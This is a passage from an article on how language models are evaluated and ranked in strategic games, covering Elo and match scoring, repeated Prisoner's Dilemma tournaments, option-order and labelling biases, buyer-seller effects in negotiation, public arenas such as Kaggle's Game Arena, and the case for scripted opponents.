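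The system schedules each pair of models in both orders and can replay the same random deal with the seats swapped. Playing both orders matters in games such as Dark Hex, a board game with hidden stones, where the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 matches. To save money, the system also schedules fewer matches for a pair once its confidence in which model is better exceeds 95%, which reduced the number of matches by 61.7%. At 98% confidence, for example, it lowers the pair's target number of matches by about a fifth.

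The confidence comes from a model that assumes there are no cycles. In the example with two Rocks, the fitted ratings would put Paper above Scissors, and after enough matches against the Rocks, the system could assign high confidence to that order. It would then schedule fewer matches between Paper and Scissors, whose results contradict the order. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed a complete chess tournament, the system reproduced the full ranking almost perfectly with 24% of the matches, but chess was the only game they could check this way. They acknowledge that they assume each model has a single strength and that the ratings depend on which models and games are included.

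A single rating also hides differences between games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings in the first release, 247.0 and 243.3, but Opus 5 won most of the board games between them, while Sol won at poker and bargaining.

Such leaderboards may well contain near-copies. The 39 models come from four companies and include five versions of Gemini Flash, which may play alike. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) simulated adding eight near-copies to a pool of eight agents and ranked only the originals. Ranking errors generally increased, especially near the top.

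Many leaderboards test whether their order is stable by recalculating it from a random part of the data. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, ranks models by Elo over 18 competitive games. In 17 of them, the typical correlation between a resampled ranking and the full one was at least 0.90, and the overall ranking was also stable across seat positions. These checks measure chance and seat effects, but they can't show how the order would change if a different kind of player entered, because every resample draws on the same models.

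Another check is to apply several ranking methods to the same results. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest for language-model agents in social situations. The organisers used Elo and several voting rules, which treat each test as a voter that ranks the agents. One experimental method, which counted every run as a separate election, produced a different order and a sole winner. When the final six agents played each other directly, that winner came second, and all the methods gave the same top three.

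Some researchers no longer look for a single ranking. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a payoff table for each context in which agents might work and computes a separate equilibrium mixture for each. The paper evaluates these mixtures by the advantage the best opposing agent could gain over each one, averaged over contexts.

### Scoring games or whole matches

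A ranking also depends on what counts as one result. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) describes a chess player who can choose between two styles against an opponent who always plays the same way. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Style | Win | Draw | Loss | Average score per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 45% | 0% | 55% | −0.10 |
| **Defence** | 10% | 75% | 15% | −0.05 |

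She is the weaker player in both styles. But in a two-game match, she can attack in the first game, then defend if she won it and attack again if she lost. She wins the match if she wins the first game and doesn't lose the second, which has probability 0.45 × (0.10 + 0.75) = 0.3825. She loses the match only if she loses both games, which has probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The remaining 31.5% of matches are drawn.

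Her expected total over the two games is still negative, at −0.1775 (−0.10 from the first game and −0.0775 from the second). Most of her match wins are by one point, while all her match losses are by two. If she and her opponent played many such matches, Elo ratings based on individual games would put her about 31 points below her opponent, while ratings based on matches would put her about 28 points above.

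Tournaments between algorithms use both kinds of scoring. Bouzy and Métivier added up payoffs over all rounds. Game Arena reduces a poker match of 100 hands to a win, a draw or a loss, which gives an algorithm a reason to protect a narrow lead.

The length of the match matters too. Anselmi and Gaujal consider a player whose attack wins 49% of games and loses 51%, and whose defence draws 95%, wins 2% and loses 3%. Her best match length is 32 games, where her chance of winning the match exceeds her chance of losing it by about 0.45. In very long matches, a player who loses on average in both styles is almost certain to lose, because her small average losses add up. If her defence wins exactly as often as it loses, she can keep her chances of winning and losing such a match about equal. If it always draws, she can attack until she is ahead and then defend. With the earlier attack that wins 45%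 of games, she would take the lead at some point in about 82% of very long matches and win all of those.

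## What do matches between language models show?

Matches in Kaggle's Game Arena do not change the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a repeated game, two such models still adapt to each other, because each one's next move depends on what has happened so far in the match.

### Adapting without new weights

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up. In each round, a program sends both models the rules of the game, the moves and scores from all earlier rounds, and a request for the next move. It then adds both answers to the record. The models learn about each other only from this text, so they adapt in context, as the small networks trained by Weis and colleagues did.

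A language model's weights, prompt and sampling settings together determine the probability of each move after every possible history. A model with a given prompt and settings is therefore a strategy for the repeated game in the same sense as tit-for-tat, though nobody can write out its rule. Q-learning and models that train between matches usually change a little at a time and keep the changes. A language model that adapts in context can switch from steady cooperation to steady defection after a single move by its opponent, but it returns to its starting point when a new conversation begins. An evaluator can therefore replay a match against the same model, which is necessary for measuring policy regret, for as long as the developer offers that version.

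Changing the prompt can change how a model adapts. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play against a script that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When they added to the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3.

A longer record of play doesn't always help a model estimate its opponent's traits. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained over a price and, in each round, estimated the other side's price limit, urgency and bargaining style. Over ten rounds, the error in these estimates stayed level or grew for every leading model. This may be partly because easy negotiations end early, leaving mostly hard ones in the later rounds.

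### What the repeated-game tournaments found

Akata and colleagues ran 1,224 ten-round matches of 2×2 games between GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with each model as both Player 1 and Player 2. GPT-4 did best overall. All three did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interest was enough, and worse in games where they had to coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a script that alternated between the two players' favourite options, a pattern people often follow. It coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. OpenAI has since replaced these models.

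Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, most of which put language models against ten scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. A typical tournament started with 24 players, two copies each of the ten scripts and two language models. In each phase, every pair played one match, which had a fixed probability, stated in the prompt, of ending after each round. Strategies that scored above average in the phase then gained copies and the others lost them, with the differences squared to speed up selection. The table shows the results after five phases for the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

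| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation | GPT's cooperation | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 |

Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns an average of 4 points a match in the 75% condition, and always defecting earns 5.33. In the 10% condition, if we ignore the 30-round limit, always cooperating earns 30 and always defecting earns 14. Gemini's switch to defection was therefore the better reply in the 75% condition.

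The average scores in the 75% condition were almost equal, however, at 2.207 a move for Gemini and 2.171 for GPT-4o mini. These averages cover different opponents, because GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when it could still find cooperative partners, while Gemini also played in three phases dominated by defectors. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the small differences in the other two rows could easily be due to chance.

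*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much larger study of more recent models. It tested 25 models on 38 games in 51,906 matches, most of them ten rounds long. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and scripts, with five matches per combination. Nine stronger models played only scripts, with one match per combination. The table shows how often three of the 25 models cooperated.

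| Model | Overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 56% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

The models knew that round 10 was the last, so no opponent could punish a defection in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its matches up to round 9 and then always defected in round 10. A test that stopped before the last round would have missed most of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

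Overall cooperation rates depend on the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly copies its opponent's previous move, so its rate of 71.5% implies that its opponents cooperated in about three quarters of rounds. Against opponents that cooperated half the time, it would cooperate about 49% of the time. Affonso found that the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated only 39% of the time, but Haiku also played other language models, some of which nearly always defected, while Opus played only scripts. This difference weakens Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative. GPT-5 Nano's rate doesn't depend on its opponents, because it defected whatever they did.

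These results may not hold for later models. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Names, letters and the order of options

Renaming the actions in a game doesn't change its payoffs, but it can change how a language model plays. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated in nearly every Prisoner's Dilemma whose actions were called Cooperate and Defect, even with different payoffs. When the actions were renamed Circle and Square, all four models in the experiment played a noisy mixture. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked their models to answer C or D, so these labels may have raised some of the cooperation rates, although Gemini still defected.

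An experiment in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) swapped the names of the two actions, so that "DEFECT" stood for the cooperative action. GPT-4.1 chose the word "DEFECT" every time. A Gemini model mostly followed the payoffs, choosing the defecting action, now called "COOPERATE", 79% of the time.

Labelling actions with neutral letters can also bias models' choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models favour the letter A even when it comes second in the list. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, finds that the cause of such biases differs between models. When they answered without reasoning first, Gemma 4 31B chose the first option in the list 78% of the time, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its letter was Z than when it was W.

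Reasoning didn't remove the effect of order. Foster gave six models a version of matching pennies in which each player should choose each side half the time. As the row player, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the option listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. Each action came first in half the prompts, so its overall share was close to 50%, as it would be in equilibrium play. With a fixed prompt, these models would have been almost completely predictable. The row player wins when the sides match, so it would win nearly every round if both players' prompts listed heads first and both models answered this way. Poland and Hutter's two identical programs had the same problem.

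Affonso shuffled the order of the options in every round of matching pennies, so a model that always picked the first one would look random because of the shuffling alone. This affects how to read Affonso's conclusion that models come close to equilibrium play in the game.

Foster also raised one of the row player's prizes. With a base prize of $10, the most extreme version of the game was:

| | Left | Right |
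|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, the column player plays Left only one time in eight, but the row player still plays Top half the time because the column player's payoffs haven't changed. All six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies. A column player who expected this and always played Right would earn about $19.50 instead of the equilibrium $15, and the row player would earn at most about $10.50 instead of $18.75. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one, the model wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

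Foster then offered the models a random-number tool. Haiku 5.5 and Luna used it in most decisions, and knowing how they played gave an opponent no measurable advantage. Against the other four models, an opponent with that knowledge could still earn about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff.

These were one-time decisions, but a record of earlier moves may make a model easier to predict. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told the models to choose each of two letters with probability 1/2, ten times, with their earlier choices in the prompt. Five of the six models came close to an even split by switching letters 80 to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. A model that did this in matching pennies would lose most rounds to an opponent who always expected a switch. GPT-4.1 had a similar weakness in the 50-round rock-paper-scissors matches of *Passing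 Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, where a short script that looked for patterns in recent moves beat it by an average of 0.215 points a round.

Some studies don't control for these effects. In the main experiment of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the options were always A and B, in that order, and the paper lists this as an unresolved question. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the order in which the prompt names the two agents also changes the strategies they play. Being called Player 1 or Player 2 can therefore affect how a model plays, even in a symmetric game.

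### Buyers, sellers and first movers

The two players in a negotiation have different roles by design. TERMS-Bench measures how much of the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay goes to the model. Each model played 1,800 negotiations against a scripted counterpart, half as buyer and half as seller, and made the first offer in half of the negotiations in each role.

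When they reached a deal, 12 of the 13 models took a larger share of the gap as sellers than as buyers. The median advantage was 3.7 percentage points, and the largest was 13.6 points, for Claude Opus 4.7. But the models closed slightly fewer deals as sellers. GLM-5.1, for example, closed every possible deal as a buyer but only 90.2% as a seller.

A difference of this size can reverse a ranking. If failed deals count as zero, the published averages imply these shares:

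| | As seller | As buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 71.6% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 64.9% | 56.4% | 60.6% |

Opus 4.7 does better than GPT-5.5 both as a buyer and as a seller, but an evaluator who tested Opus 4.7 only as a buyer and GPT-5.5 only as a seller would rank GPT-5.5 first, because sellers have an advantage. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether that advantage comes from the models or from the simulator's price limits.

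The seller doesn't always have the advantage. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), buyers won 53.5% of 1,737 games between models and sellers won 41.0%. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) measures the seller's normalised gain minus the buyer's. When neither side had private information, this difference ranged from −0.06 for Opus 4.7, which had the largest seller's advantage in TERMS-Bench, to +0.19 for Qwen3.5-9B. Private information had a much larger effect, but the uninformed side did better, whereas standard theory predicts that the informed side should. The buyer came out ahead by 0.17 to 0.41 when only the seller was informed, and the seller came out ahead by 0.25 to 0.36 when only the buyer was informed.

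Which side makes the first offer can also affect the outcome. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found lower average prices when the buyer opened. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared 1,080 negotiations opened by buyers with 1,080 opened by sellers and found that the final terms were closer to the opening offer when the buyer made it.

The same role can also help one model and hurt another. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) had every model play both first and second. For most models the win rates differed by less than five percentage points, but when moving first, Gemini 2 Flash won 13.2 percentage points more often and ChatGPT-4o won 21.7 points less often. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), which used older models, GPT-4o was a much better seller than GPT-3.5 but a much worse buyer.

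### Public arenas and what their ratings show

Kaggle's Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess exhibition between eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, it was a knockout with matches of up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points won the match. Chance has a large effect on such short matches. A model that beat another in 60% of games, with no draws, would win a four-game match outright only 48% of the time and lose it 18% of the time.

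The arena's leaderboard is based on more evidence. Chessdom (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that each pair of models played more than 40 matches, using text alone and no tools. It gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok. Under Elo's formula, a 291-point lead means o3 should score about 84% of the available points against Grok.

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings, and Game Arena had added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* cites the Gemini 3 models' lead over the Gemini 2.5 models as evidence of rapid progress. Ratings can support that claim if both generations played in the same pool and under the same conditions. They can't show how a model would play with tools, or whether it adapts to an opponent, since a model could earn a high rating by playing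 the same way against everyone. Google instead points to the models' written reasoning as evidence of strategic thinking.

In *TextCraft* (2026), a text-based strategy game, 18 models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 played a ten-round Swiss tournament, which pairs players with similar scores and never repeats a pairing. Each pair played ten games, two on each of five symmetric maps with starting positions swapped. Each model met ten of its 17 possible opponents, and the tournament took 900 games. Strong models meet stronger opponents in this format, so win rates need adjusting for opponent strength.

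The tournament also compared the models at their best settings instead of their defaults. In preliminary matches, the highest level of reasoning worked best for 14 of the 18 models, but allowing a model to keep notes during a game helped only three.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a generator to create 50 new card games, which no model could have memorised. The generator rejects any game in which random play gives one seat more than 65% of the wins, but some of the remaining games still favour one seat, so each pair of models played every deal twice, with the seats swapped and the same random seed. Across 40,412 matches, GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, 0.72 chips a game, but its lead over the next three models was within the statistical uncertainty.

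The *GENSTRAT* ratings also predicted results on newly generated games, a board game, a market and a negotiation better than a general leaderboard of model capability did. This supports a claim about general strategic skill more strongly than a high chess rating alone would. Rating the same matches by wins instead of chips gave a somewhat different order, with a correlation of 0.77. The models had no memory of earlier deals, so the ratings measure how well they play an unfamiliar opponent and give little evidence of how well they learn to exploit one.

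### The case for scripted opponents

When two language models bargain, a poor result may come from the model under test or from its opponent. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a scripted opponent whose hidden price limit, urgency and decision rule are all known to the evaluator. Every model faces the same 1,800 situations with the same random numbers, and the evaluator can calculate how well an ideal player would have done. Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76.3% as much as this ideal player. GPT-4o mini earned 22.2%, less than a simple rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room to bargain with each offer.

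A scripted opponent is cheap, since an evaluator pays for only one model's answers in a matrix game. It also stays the same, so benchmark designers can test next year's models against the tit-for-tat they use today, while a developer may withdraw or change a model used as an opponent. An arena gives up this stability for opponents that improve. One announcement of Game Arena, quoted by chess.com in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, calls it an "evergreen" benchmark because its difficulty rises with the strength of the models. As the other models improve, a model's rating can fall even if its play stays the same.

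Scripts also have a drawback, because the best-known ones appear throughout the literature on game theory and models often identify them. Payne and Alloui-Cros found many written explanations in which a model guessed its opponent's likely strategy and chose its move accordingly. Newly written programs reduce this problem. Shadarevian and colleagues had language models write some, and a player earned about 0.7 chips more per game when the prompt disclosed its opponent's program. A repeated match could test how much of its opponent's program a model can work out for itself.

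Language models may also behave differently against scripts than against other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85.2% of the time among the ten scripts and 92.5% in a tournament with the same 10% ending probability but only two scripts and two other language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that it recognised more capable opponents. A simpler explanation is that the other two models cooperated on about 96% of their moves, while several of the scripts left out of the second tournament defected without provocation.

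Q-learning with a recorded random seed is as repeatable as tit-for-tat, but it adapts its play to the model instead of following a fixed rule. Adding a few such learners to the usual scripts would test a language model against adaptive opponents, and the same learners could later be used to test its successor.
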